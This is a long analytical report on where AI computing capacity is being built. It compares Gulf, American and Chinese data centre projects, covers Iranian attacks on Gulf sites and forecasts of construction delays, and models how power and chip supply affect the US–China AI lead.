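Gas remains essential because the region has little wind or hydropower. The UAE produces much of its own gas, but its power supply also depends on large pipeline imports from Qatar. Chambers warns that new gas plants could become a burden if demand from data centres falls short. They also make climate targets harder to meet.

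More than 5,000 people were working on Stargate UAE in December 2025. Like most large projects in the UAE, the project depends on foreign builders and engineers, who can leave. CSIS points out that closed airspace, higher insurance costs and drone attacks on cities give them reasons to do so.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In early March, its drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Reuters and CSIS count two damaged sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain, while *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) counts two in total.

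The attacks disrupted banking and payments, and AWS advised customers to consider moving their work out of the region. Its services there were still disrupted in September. The data centres attacked were ordinary cloud facilities rather than large AI sites, but Iran also published a list of 29 technology targets in the Gulf and Israel, including facilities of Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. CSIS reports that AWS systems used by Gulf banks were also processing targeting data for the US military, which made it easier for Iran to describe them as military targets.

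In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already attacked. The location had not been public before then.

Soliman argues that the Gulf can protect its data centres. By 6 May Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, and about 93% of the missiles and 95% of the drones had failed to hit anything. These rates are impressive for a whole country, but less reassuring for a single data centre, which can't be moved or hidden. If 20 drones attacked one and each had an independent 5% chance of getting through, there would be a 64% chance of at least one hit. Each 100 MW building at Stargate UAE will cost almost $4 billion to build and equip, at Epoch AI's prices, though a single drone might damage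 only part of it.

The UAE has started to change its plans for that reason. Reuters' sources expect the first gigawatt to go ahead at the original site with extra protection, and the rest of the 5 GW to be spread across a network of data centres around the country. Officials are considering interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings. They may put the most sensitive systems inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviews the project's details.

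Spreading the sites out would limit the damage from one attack but give up some of the advantages of building in Abu Dhabi. Each site would need its own power lines and backup supply. Hundt and colleagues explain that electricity arrangements differ between emirates, and the mountains are mostly in the north and east, outside Abu Dhabi. The grid could therefore be a bigger problem than for a single campus. Smaller sites are also less suitable for the largest training runs, although they can still run inference.

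### How far the war affects AI investment

Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas trade. CSIS estimates that Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Iraq and Kuwait together lost 6.7 million barrels a day of export capacity. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could still export some oil through pipelines that avoid the strait.

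In April, when the strait was still mostly closed, Epoch AI expected the closure to have only a limited effect on AI worldwide. Gas prices had risen by about 70% in Europe and Asia, but American prices had barely changed because US export terminals were already full. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC spends less than 3% of its revenue on electricity, so it could afford much higher prices. Chip factories need helium, and the Gulf supplies about a third of the world's, but they can usually outbid other buyers.

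Epoch AI thought the Gulf was unlikely to host more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres even without a war. It was more concerned about a fall in Gulf investment. The sovereign wealth funds of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold more than $5 trillion, but lower oil exports leave them less to invest. Still, the tens of billions of dollars a year that Gulf investors put into AI are small compared with total spending on AI data centres and equipment, which could soon exceed $1 trillion a year.

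CSIS is more worried about politics. It argues that the UAE's close alignment with the United States and Israel may have made it a target, and that Gulf governments will now want more independence from Washington. But the UAE's access to AI chips depends on that alignment, so moving away from the United States to reduce the risk of attack could increase the risk of losing access to chips.

Soliman, who writes for the Middle East Institute in Washington, thinks the Gulf still has its advantages of patient state investors, abundant energy and a location close to users in South Asia and East Africa. His argument about location is the weakest, because a site in the Gulf shortens the delay for users in South Asia by less than a fifth of a second compared with one in the eastern United States, which hardly matters for a language model. His argument about investors has held up better. The UAE ambassador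 Yousef al-Otaiba told a Washington conference in May that his country was "doubling down" on American technology, and the Canadian investor Brookfield kept its $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar.

Later deals suggest that Gulf funds are still willing to invest in AI, including outside the region. In July 2026, a group including Abu Dhabi's MGX and the American investor BlackRock completed its purchase of the US data centre company Aligned at a valuation of $40 billion (Rahman, 2026, *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*). The group had agreed the purchase before the war, so its new $5 billion commitment is better evidence that it is still willing to invest. In November, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a role in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across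 energy, government, investment*). If the Gulf starts to seem too dangerous for large data centres, its funds can pay for more of them in the United States, where developers would need no American export licence but might wait years for power.

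## Which system delivers on schedule?

A developer can build a data centre quickly and still open it late. In March 2025 the developer DataOne planned to finish the first 50 MW of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius in four months. It took ten or eleven months, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an analysis by Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis. That was still very fast by the industry's standards.

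Speed is how long a project takes, and predictability is how closely the opening date matches the plan. Both can describe a single site or a whole country. An AI company waiting for a particular site needs it to open on time, while a rival government cares more about the country's total computing capacity. In the United States, individual projects are often late, but total capacity keeps growing fast. Chinese and Gulf developers disclose much less about their schedules, so outsiders can't calculate comparable delay rates for them.

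### How many American projects are late?

The most widely quoted forecast comes from Sightline Climate (2026), a research firm that tracks 777 data centres of more than 50 MW announced since 2024. In February 2026, developers around the world planned to open about 140 of them that year, totalling 16 GW. Only about 5 GW was under construction, mostly in the United States. The other 11 GW was still at the announcement stage, although construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. Sightline Climate predicted that 30% to 50% of the 16 GW would not open by the end of the year.

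It also found that 26% of the capacity due in 2025 was late. Latitude Media instead reports that 26% of 110 projects were late. The two measures could easily differ, because a 1 GW site has twenty times the capacity of a 50 MW site, but each counts as one project.

SynMax, which analyses satellite images, reached a similar result for the United States. It looks for signs of construction progress, such as cleared land and foundations, and compares them with permits, company statements and interviews. In April 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, based on SynMax's data, that about 40% of AI data centres due that year were likely to open more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy denied that their projects were behind schedule.

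In the past, on average, about 72% of American data centres due within the next four quarters opened on time, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). The bank expects that share to fall.

| Source | Data centres covered | Share late or cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | Worldwide, due in 2025 | 26% |
| Sightline Climate | Worldwide, due in 2026 | 30% to 50% (forecast) |
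| SynMax | United States, due in 2026 | About 40%, by more than three months (forecast) |
| Goldman Sachs | United States, due within four quarters, past average | 28% |
| Goldman Sachs | United States, due within one year | About 40% (forecast) |
| Goldman Sachs | United States, due within two years | About 50% (forecast) |

Knuhtsen and colleagues think such forecasts greatly exaggerate the problem, because many of the projects counted as late never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. Energy Abundance, for example, announced a 5 GW campus in Texas with 300 MW to open that year, but satellite images show no construction. SemiAnalysis expects projects like this to open in 2028 or later. Over six months, its forecast of what the biggest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%, and its forecast for sites that landlords build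 for tenants changed by less than 5%.

Other counts support SemiAnalysis's claim that Sightline Climate's list is incomplete. Sightline Climate counted nearly 6 GW of new capacity worldwide in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, while Goldman Sachs counted 8.5 GW in the United States alone. The missing sites probably include many ordinary projects by experienced companies, which tend to finish closer to schedule. However, SemiAnalysis sells a competing dataset, and a forecast can stay the same for six months and still be wrong.

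Both firms find that newer developers have the most trouble. Core Scientific, a recent entrant, planned to deliver 250 MW to the cloud company CoreWeave by the end of 2025, much of it in Denton, Texas. Permits, bad weather and a redesign for new Nvidia chips slowed the work. Epoch AI estimates that the Denton site had the computing power of only about 40,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025. It expected the site to reach the equivalent of 250,000 six months later.

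Some delayed projects have been cancelled without an announcement. Sightline Climate had recorded only nine cancelled projects by February, but its analyst Olivia Wang says in *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead. Fermi America's huge site in Texas could be one of these projects. *Trump-branded AI data center megaproject stalls, CEO departs* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company dropped its target of 1.1 GW by the end of 2026. It still had no main tenant at the time.

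### What 2026 has shown so far

The year isn't over, so there is no final count to compare with these forecasts. A July report by the energy intelligence firm Currence agrees with Sightline Climate's prediction but adds no new evidence for it. Network World's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* shows that the report used the same 777 projects and the same 16, 5 and 11 GW figures.

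SynMax's own update, *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026), was more mixed. It found in June that several projects due in the next few quarters were ahead of schedule, but that companies had put off about 4.5 GW until late 2027. It also found that half of the projects originally due in the last quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, about eighteen months ahead, but many of those due in the last quarter of 2027 hadn't done so by June 2026. The worst delays may therefore still be to come.

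Goldman Sachs counted 2.2 GW of new American capacity in the first quarter of 2026 and forecast 11.5 GW for the rest of the year, which would require a much faster pace of about 3.8 GW a quarter. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports record construction by the middle of the year in the main American markets, where only 1.4% of capacity was vacant.

For a more direct test, the table compares Epoch AI's projections from about June 2026 for the largest sites with its estimates in early December.

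| Site | Forecast for December (H100e) | Estimate in December (H100e) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 | 1,475,000 | +34% |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,000,000 | 1,019,000 | +2% |
| New Carlisle | 820,000 | 818,000 | 0% |
| Prometheus | 1,000,000 | 770,000 | −23% |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 740,000 | 769,000 | +4% |
| Total | 4,660,000 | 4,851,000 | +4% |

The forecasts for single sites were off by up to a third, but the total was off by only 4%. The total makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because the table contains only the sites that were largest in December. Epoch AI also expected a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to reach 990,000 H100e in mid-November, which would normally have put it among the top five. If nothing there is running yet, the six sites including Cedar Rapids are together 14% below the forecast.

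Some of the differences may also come from better information rather than faster or slower building. In April, Epoch AI cut its estimate for the finished Prometheus site from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e after learning that several buildings weren't for AI, according to its *Changelog*.

### Why the record keeps rising

The record for computing capacity at a single site doubles about every seven months, compared with ten months for IT power, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI based the seven-month figure on only ten observations, and the sites' opening dates could be wrong by three months either way. When Epoch AI varied the data at random to allow for such errors, the doubling time ranged from about five to ten months.

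Extending that trend to early December 2026 gives about 1.5 million H100e, almost exactly what Colossus 2 has. The match is partly luck, because the record rises in jumps. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, but the trend would reach 2.9 million by the start of July 2027.

The record can rise steadily even when delays are frequent, because only one site has to open on time to set a new one. Suppose three sites are each due to break the record in the same month, and each has a 40% chance of being late for unrelated reasons. The chance that all three are late is 0.4³, or about 6%. The United States usually has several contenders from different companies, so a delay at one of them seldom holds back the record for long.

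Sites that set records are also faster than average, since slow ones rarely set them. Colossus 2 had no computing capacity in February 2025 and 1,246 MW of IT power less than two years later. Stargate Abilene took about two and a half years from the start of construction to full capacity. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that many of the sites Epoch AI tracks are designed to reach full capacity within two years, but they may not meet that target. These times also leave out much of the preparation. Knuhtsen and colleagues find that getting from buying the land to delivering the data centre can take more than four years.

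### Stargate's American sites

In January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres for OpenAI. Epoch AI reviewed Stargate's seven American sites in April 2026. The power figures include cooling and electrical losses, and the last column adds later evidence.

| Site | Planned power (GW) | Construction began | Expected completion | Latest evidence |
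|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Spring 2024 | Third quarter of 2026 | At full capacity by December 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Summer 2025 | Late 2028 | First of ten buildings getting its roof in April 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico (Project Jupiter) | 2.2 | Late 2025 | Late 2028 | Buildings without power in November 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Summer 2025 | Late 2028 | No computers running in July 2026 |
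| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Early 2026 | Late 2028 | Foundations in February 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Late 2025 | Late 2028 | Foundations in March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Late 2025 | Unknown | Some cleared land in February 2026 |

Abilene, the most advanced site, was a few months late. Epoch AI moved its projected opening date for the last two buildings from July to November 2026. Abilene is one of the best-documented AI data centres in the world, but Epoch AI's mid-April estimate that 0.6 GW was running there was double the roughly 0.3 GW that a post by Oracle later implied.

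Whether the Shackelford County site is late depends on what its developer, Vantage, promised. The *Financial Times* report treated the entire site as due in the second half of 2026, which would make it years late. According to Epoch AI, Vantage had promised only the first building by then. SynMax thought one building could be ready by the end of 2026 but considered 2027 more realistic.

Oracle told investors in June 2026 that it would deliver capacity at Project Jupiter to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expected the first power only in 2029, mainly because the site had no gas pipeline. Oracle is better informed, but it has a strong interest in reassuring investors, and the pipeline's later troubles support the 2029 date.

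OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced in April that the company had passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reports that this figure refers to signed contracts. Abilene was the only Stargate site running at the time, with about 3% of that capacity.

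OpenAI had also announced plans to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but chose to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took over a 900 MW site next door. The United States will probably still get the computing capacity.

### Why a total can be easier to predict than its parts

A simple model shows when delays at individual sites average out. Suppose a country has *n* projects of equal size, each with a probability *p* of being late, and the outcomes of any two projects have a correlation *ρ*. If *ρ* is 0, one delay tells you nothing about the others. If it is 1, all the projects are on time or all are late. The standard deviation of the share that is late, a measure of how far it typically strays from its average, is:

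$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

For 140 projects with a 40% chance of delay, the results are:

| Correlation between projects | Standard deviation of the share late | Equivalent capacity, out of 16 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 percentage points | 0.7 GW |
| 0.1 | 16 percentage points | 2.6 GW |
| 1 | 49 percentage points (all late or none) | 7.8 GW |

If delays were independent, between 36% and 44% of the 140 projects would usually be late. A planner couldn't say which sites would be late but could predict the total quite well. A correlation of only 0.1 between delays widens the usual range to between 24% and 56%. The late share is then no more predictable than it would be for nine or ten independent projects, and adding thousands more projects would hardly help.

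American developers build in different states and use different utilities, designs and power sources, which lowers the correlation. But they compete for the same transformers, turbines, electricians and memory chips, so it can't be zero. Sightline Climate's forecast of 30% to 50% would fit a correlation of about 0.03 if the range covers one standard deviation either way. That seems low for an industry with so many shared suppliers, and a bad year could easily fall outside the range.

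The model also treats all projects as the same size. A few giant sites hold a large share of the planned capacity, so the total in gigawatts is less predictable than the table suggests. Stargate's seven American sites vary in size, so the late share of their capacity is about as uncertain as it would be for six equal sites. Even if the delays were independent, that share would have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. OpenAI therefore faces much more uncertainty about its own supply than the United States does about its total.

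Frequent delays also reduce total computing capacity by less than they seem to. If 40% of sites open six months late, the average delay across all sites is 2.4 months. In a country where capacity is growing quickly, that is a noticeable loss, but much smaller than permanently losing 40% of the new capacity.

Total data center capacity can be predicted only a year or two ahead, although most of the projects that could open are already known. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) raised the forecast of American capacity in 2030 to 118 GW, 52% above the forecast from seven months earlier, mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW of projects.

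### Chinese directives and Gulf campuses

In China, one decision in Beijing can affect every project at once. The 2025 change in solar pricing set off a rush of construction across the country and then a slump. An order about data centres, such as the ban on new large sites in cities that underuse their existing ones, could have a similar effect.

Delays can be highly correlated even if most projects finish on time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of Chinese projects are late in a normal year, but once a decade a central decision delays them all. The long-run average would be 19%, less than half the 40% in the American example. China would look more reliable in nine years out of ten and far worse in the tenth. Beijing can also speed up a project by giving it priority for land, power lines and loans.

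Chinese builders work fast, but their data centres can still open late. The second building at Huawei's Horinger site looked almost complete about fifteen months before it seemed fully operational, three times as long as Epoch AI normally allows for fitting out. If a chip shortage caused the delay, the same problem could affect every Chinese site that depends on Huawei. A single factory problem at SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, could then delay many data centres that have enough electricity.

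The Gulf has too few large sites to estimate a delay rate, and the two projects considered here have the same developer, Khazna. By SynMax's three-month threshold, Stargate UAE's first two buildings would count as on time if their chips are running soon, while the Ajman site was clearly late.

Dividing the rest of the UAE's 5 GW among several sites would help protect against a fire, a construction fault or a single drone strike, but a change in American export policy could still stop chip deliveries to all of them.

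### Delays that outsiders can't see

American delays can be traced in public documents. Fermi America had to disclose its missed target in an investor filing, and FERC's records show how far Project Jupiter's pipeline has progressed. The developer QTS publishes the status of its projects on its website. About a quarter of its nearly 5 GW of projects was still under construction in early 2026, despite commitments to open by the end of 2025. Few American companies are that open, and Latitude Media reports that Amazon, Meta and Stargate don't share their timelines.

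Chinese and Gulf projects have fewer public permits, lawsuits and outside investors to reveal a delay, so they could appear to be on time more often than American projects even if they weren't. If 40% of projects were late in both China and the United States, but observers noticed 90% of American delays and only 30% of Chinese ones, the published rates of delay would be 36% for the United States and 12% for China.

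The American delay rate also looks too high because speculative projects that never get built are counted as late. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, nearly five times the state's record demand.

Satellite images can reduce these biases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check because permits and company statements alone aren't reliable enough. But Epoch AI's search concentrates on the United States, and an image shows only how far construction has progressed. Judging whether a site is late also requires its planned opening date, which a Chinese company may never have published.

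## Does the difference in electricity supply change who leads in AI?

American data centres often open late, yet the American share of the world's AI computing is still rising. Using Epoch AI's data, 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the United States has received 72% of new AI computing capacity since 2022 and 78% in the first half of 2026. So far, China's electricity supply hasn't started to move it into the lead.

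The argument is therefore about the next few years. Some people think a power shortage already limits the United States and will give China the lead. Others expect American developers to pay whatever is needed to get around the shortage. Still others think that chips will limit China until about 2030, when its chips will be good enough for its electricity supply to become an advantage.

### The "electron gap"

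In September, OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) gave the first view its best-known name, the "electron gap" between China and the United States. A month later, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, used the term in a letter to the White House science office. He wrote that China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51 GW, and he asked the government to set a target of 100 GW a year.

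The gap between China's and America's new generating capacity is a poor measure of how much AI each country can run. Only about 74 GW of the capacity China added in 2024 could run in any weather, and most of its power went to factories and cities. The American total also included a lot of solar and battery capacity.

The 100 GW target is also far more than data centres need. The United States should have about 56 GW of data centres at the end of 2026, according to Everlyn and colleagues, and BloombergNEF forecasts 118 GW in 2030, which implies growth of about 16 GW a year. Even if all the new capacity were solar, 100 GW would still produce about 25 GW on average. Lehane said that the target would also cover other new demand and the replacement of old plants, so it is better understood as a plan for the whole economy.

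CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling* proposes that AI capability grows with the power available multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, from chips to software. Efficiency is measured in tokens per joule, and a watt is a joule per second, so multiplying the two gives the number of tokens a country can produce each second. CSIS concludes that power is now the main constraint on AI progress.

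"Watt's Law" describes a country that has more chips than it can power. It has no term for the number of chips, so it would greatly overstate what China can do today. CSIS considers what would happen if China made enough chips of its own, even inefficient ones. Export controls would then raise the cost of Chinese AI without preventing it, and cheap power would offset some of that cost. The argument therefore depends on Chinese chip production, which is the weakest part of China's position.

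### Paying to get around the shortage

Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 newsletter that developers would pay to solve America's AI power problem. Electricity is about 7% of the yearly cost of an American AI data center, so developers can afford to pay several times the usual price for some of their power.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. At about $3 billion per gigawatt, enough fuel cells for 16 GW of new data centres a year would cost roughly $48 billion, or 7% of that total.

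Manufacturers couldn't deliver that many fuel cells, and the makers of gas turbines also have long waiting lists. Developers would have to combine both with solar panels, batteries and spare capacity on the existing grid. Norris and colleagues estimated that large American grids had room for 76 GW of new demand if the new users could cut their use for a few hours a year. That is more than the growth BloombergNEF expects by 2030. But some of that room is in places where the local lines are full, and developers can't always get a permit or a pipeline route by paying more.

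The best evidence for this view is that American developers took a growing share of the world's new chips in 2025 and 2026, even though power was already scarce. That could change if demand grows faster than utilities and manufacturers can respond, so the evidence is much stronger for the next two or three years than for the 2030s.

### Will the constraints switch around 2030?

A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gives a short version of the third view. By 2030, China might have learned to make extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. The United States would by then face worse power shortages, which China would avoid, so China could overtake it in both computing and AI capability.

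This can be right only if American power falls short even at high prices and Chinese factories make far more chips, or far better ones. Current forecasts don't support the second condition. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. It also expects Nvidia's best chip in 2027 to have, on paper, about 17.5 times the performance of Huawei's.

China is becoming less dependent on foreign chips. Foreign suppliers provided 90% of its AI chips in 2021 and less than 60% in 2025, and Morgan Stanley thinks they could provide 25% within about five years, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*. But Chinese suppliers' share can rise simply because Nvidia sells less in China, so this is weak evidence that China's total supply of AI chips is catching up.

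A breakthrough in EUV would matter a great deal, but probably not by 2030, because a factory needs years to go from a working machine to mass production, and AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory. The switch is plausible in the 2030s.

### The largest training run of 2030

Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry research group, forecast in 2025 that the largest training run of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW. The United States and China could each generate that much. By Epoch AI's figures, 16 GW is less than 3% of average generation in the United States and less than 1.5% in China.

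Delivering so much power to one site, or to several sites linked by fast networks, is harder. Colossus 2, the largest site today, has 1.25 GW of IT power. The largest site's power would have to double about every 29 months to reach 4 GW by the end of 2030, and every 13 months to reach 16 GW, even if the whole 16 GW went to the computers. It has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so growth could slow somewhat and still reach the top of the forecast. But the largest project now under construction will reach only 2.3 GW in 2028, so reaching 16 GW would require several much larger projects to start soon.

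China would have the opposite problem, with enough electricity but too few chips. At Colossus 2's efficiency, with a fifth added for cooling and losses, 4 GW runs about 4 million H100e. A Chinese company using chips like those at Huawei's Horinger site would need 10 GW for the same capacity, which China could supply easily. But at its 2026 rate, Huawei would need four and a half years to make the chips, or eighteen years to make enough for the capacity at the top of the forecast.

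These figures will change by 2030 as better chips let American runs do more computing per gigawatt. China will find it harder to match those runs unless its own chips improve as quickly.

### How long would China take to catch up?

The time to parity depends on the size of the American lead and on how fast each country's computing capacity grows. Suppose the United States has *R* times as much as China, and the two totals grow each year by factors of *g*<sub>U</sub> and *g*<sub>C</sub>. After *t* years the lead is *R* × (*g*<sub>U</sub>/*g*<sub>C</sub>)<sup>*t*</sup>. Setting that equal to 1 gives:

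$$t=\frac{\ln R}{\ln(g_C/g_U)}$$

If the United States starts with five times China's computing capacity, and capacity multiplies by 2.5 each year in China and by 1.5 in the United States, China catches up in about 3.2 years. If both grow at the same rate, China never catches up, however fast that rate is.

Epoch AI's latest shares, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, give a US lead of 7.2 to 1. They cover chips received since 2022, but older chips hardly affect the total. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses a lead of 9 to 1. Someone who thinks Chinese companies can use many more chips than these shares show, through smuggling and renting, might use 5 to 1. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that chips equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, so the uncertainty is large.

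| China's yearly growth | US yearly growth | Lead of 5 | Lead of 7.2 | Lead of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 1.5× | 3.2 years | 3.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 2.5× | 1.7× | 4.2 years | 5.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 2.5× | 2.5× | Never | Never | Never |
| 2.2× | 3.3× | Never | Never | Never |

The last row is closest to recent experience. According to Epoch AI estimates quoted in *Weekly*, Chinese companies' computing capacity grew about 2.2 times a year, from 244,000 H100e at the start of 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025. These estimates exclude smuggled chips and chips located abroad. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's total, most of which is in the United States, has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At these rates, the ratio of American to Chinese capacity would grow by about half every year.

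The world's total AI computing power will probably grow more slowly from now on. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the installed total will eventually grow at about the same rate. The third row assumes that both countries match that rate.

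American computing capacity would grow as slowly as 1.5 times a year only if there were a severe power shortage. At record-setting sites, computing capacity per watt of IT power has grown about 1.4 times a year, mostly because of better chips. If that improvement continues, capacity would grow 1.5 times a year if the power available for AI grew by only about 7% a year. BloombergNEF's forecast implies that power for all American data centres will grow by about 20% a year, starting from the 56 GW that Everlyn and colleagues expect this year. Computing capacity would then grow 1.7 times a year, as in the second row, or faster if AI takes a rising share of data-centre power.

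Growth of 2.5 times a year is at least as hard to achieve in China. Chinese companies probably have about 4 million H100e in China now, if their 2025 total, including the middle estimate for smuggled chips, grew 2.2 times this year. To grow 2.5 times in 2027, they would need another 6 million, nearly seven times what Huawei will make in 2026. The 3 million H200s that McGuire considered would supply half of the 6 million, if Washington allowed the sales.

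It would also be very expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger cost $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100e, or $79,000 each, including the buildings. At that price, 6 million would cost about $470 billion, more than three times what Rhodium Group expects all of China to spend on AI in 2026. China's six leading AI companies have about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so most of the money would have to come from the state or from other businesses.

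In the first row, China could run short even of electricity. With a lead of 7.2, both countries would have about 140 million H100e when China caught up. With chips like Horinger's, China's share would need about 350 GW, which is more than all the capacity other than wind and solar that it would add in three years at the 2025 rate. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, it would need about 140 GW. China's surplus is therefore large enough to power a few giant sites full of weak chips, but it couldn't easily power enough of those chips to match the United States.

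China could reach parity sooner by putting most of its chips into one project. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* presents a scenario in which China pools two-thirds of its computing while American companies keep competing with each other. It forecasts that the leading American company will have 15% to 20% of the world's computing. If China has 10% in total, a pooled project would have about 7%, and the leading American company would have only two to three times as much. At the growth rates in the first row, the project would catch up with that company in about two years. Spare power in Inner Mongolia would make such a project easier to host, but Beijing would have to take the chips from companies that want them for their own customers.

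### How far computing decides the lead

The United States has seven times as much computing power as China, but its lead in AI is less than a year. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American developers are six to nine months ahead. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the average lag of Chinese models since 2023 at seven months.

Better algorithms explain much of the difference. They let a developer reach the same capability with less computing, and they spread through published papers, staff who change jobs and models trained on a rival's answers. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in AI capabilities. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier,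 each took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports.

That is a surprisingly small amount. If Horinger's chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, the site could do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about five weeks. This estimate does not account for the trouble Chinese developers have had training on Huawei chips. But neither electricity nor the number of chips would stop a Chinese company from training a model of that size, if it knew how Anthropic had done it.

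A computing lead can be converted into time. If algorithmic improvements mean a developer needs *a* times less computing each year for the same result, having *R* times as much computing as a rival is equivalent to ln(*R*)/ln(*a*) years of progress. Estimates of *a* vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds a factor of about six. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60, based on the models that have reached each level of capability with the least computing so far. It also cites an older estimate of three for the first stage of training, covering 2012 to 2023.

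| Yearly fall in the computing needed | A sevenfold lead (7.2×) is worth |
|---|---|
| 3× | 22 months |
| 6× | 13 months |
| 16× | 9 months |
| 60× | 6 months |

The observed lag of about seven months fits the higher estimates best. MIRI's method measures how few resources developers need to match a result that others have already achieved, which is much easier than achieving it first. Chinese developers are often matching earlier results in this way.

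The same method gives the effect of a power shortage. Suppose a shortage reduces American computing growth from 2.5 times to 1.7 times for one year. The United States would end the year with about a third less computing than it would have had without the shortage. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, 2.6 months of algorithmic progress would make up for that.

This treats algorithms as if they improved on their own, but researchers need computing to test their ideas. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) build a model in which spending on computing also drives algorithmic progress. They measure AI's capability by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. This task length and computing both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, from which they derive that the two growth rates must be proportional.

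In that model, slowing computing growth from 2.5 to 1.7 times would slow AI progress by about 42%. A year of shortage would then delay American progress by five months, and seventeen months would delay it by about seven, the whole American lead. This is the strongest argument for OpenAI's warning, because China could catch up by progressing at its present speed, without matching American computing.

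China might not manage that, since its developers would also slow down if they depend on copying American advances. The model also rules out AI improving its own algorithms without more computing, and it describes long-run trends, so it gives only a rough estimate for a single year. Still, it shows that a lasting American power shortage could affect the lead several years before China had as many chips as the United States.

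Parrack estimates the value of computing another way. He thinks a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much computing as its Chinese counterpart, and that this lets it do research about 1.9 times faster. By these estimates, research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing. Doubling computing makes research only about 40% faster because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

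Computing capacity matters more once the models are trained. Parrack points out that a country with nine times as much can run about nine times as many copies of equally good AI systems in its companies and armed forces. Those copies need power constantly, so total electricity supply matters more for using AI widely than for training the best model. China's surplus electricity would be most useful for running AI widely if China had the chips.

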